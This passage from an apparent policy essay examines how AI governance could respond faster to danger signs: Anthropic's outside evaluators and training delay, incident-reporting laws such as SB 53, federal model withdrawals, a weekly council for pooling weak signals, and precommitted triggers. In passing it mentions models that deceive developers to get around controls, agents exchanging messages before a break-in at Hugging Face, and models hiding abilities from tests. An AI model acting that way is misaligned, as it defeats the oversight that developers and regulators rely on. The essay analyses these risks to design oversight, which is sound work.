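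Karpf's objection to the outside evaluators is more practical. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. Anthropic has since given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This arrangement should make it harder to hide a problem, but it creates no penalty for ignoring one.

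Anthropic has also accepted some delay. Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect these steps to cost the company much. The 14-day wait is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave if caution became expensive.

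### How long governments took

The law took longer to change than Amodei's mind did. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53, a narrower law that Anthropic supported, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in 2027. The European Union sets a limit of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

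These laws gather information faster than Congress or a parliament could use it, but they may miss the events most worth learning from. As passed, SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would depend on how lawyers read the deception provision. American nuclear regulators would learn far less if they studied only events that caused injuries.

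The US federal government moved faster by using powers it already had. A June executive order set up a voluntary system under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Officials could evidently act within weeks, but companies and the public could not know in advance which finding would lead to a withdrawal or what would end it.

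Amodei also reported that by the end of November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and had backed outside evaluators in an accord on superintelligence. The hotline could save time if an AI-driven attack crossed borders. Like the state laws, it provides a way to warn an official but doesn't specify the response.

### Putting weak signals together

A former head of the US cybersecurity agency has proposed a council that would meet every week to assess weak signals of danger. Each organisation may have only a signal too weak to act on, a problem that the council would address but reporting deadlines alone cannot.

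Suppose three companies each estimate a 5% chance that a serious danger exists, and each then sees a warning sign that is twice as likely if it does. Each company should raise its estimate to about 10%. If the signs are independent, a council that also started at 5% and saw all three should raise its estimate to about 30%. This calculation fails if the signs share a cause, as when several companies use the same testing contractor, so the council would need to know how each test was run as well as what it found.

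A council that met weekly would have had time to ask why the agents were exchanging messages, because two weeks passed between OpenAI's June alert and the July break-in. The break-in lasted about three days, so it might have fallen between meetings. Someone would also have had to send the council the alert.

### Deciding before the sign appears

A government or company can save more time by deciding its response in advance. If a dangerous ability appears six months before the last moment to act, a law that takes a year to pass will come too late. A measure already adopted that takes effect within 60 days of the ability appearing would leave four months.

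Anthropic's safety policy called for stronger protection once a model's ability to help people make dangerous weapons crossed a threshold. In May 2025 the company switched on that protection for Claude Opus 4 without waiting to establish that the model had crossed the threshold, because it could no longer rule this out. But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and it usually knows more about the test results than anyone who might object.

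A public commitment could borrow from the adversarial collaboration, which aimed to have both sides agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. METR's finding would be a good trigger in one respect, since nearly everyone expected it to be bad news and the sceptics would raise their estimates tenfold. But the wording would have to be tighter, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether the condition was met. The commitment should also state what would end the restriction, or a restriction triggered by a false alarm could last for years.

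Even a precise trigger fails if models hide the relevant ability or if nobody runs the test. Amodei's proposed speed limit avoids this problem because every new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one, whether or not anyone had seen a warning. The drawback is that harmless models would have to wait too.
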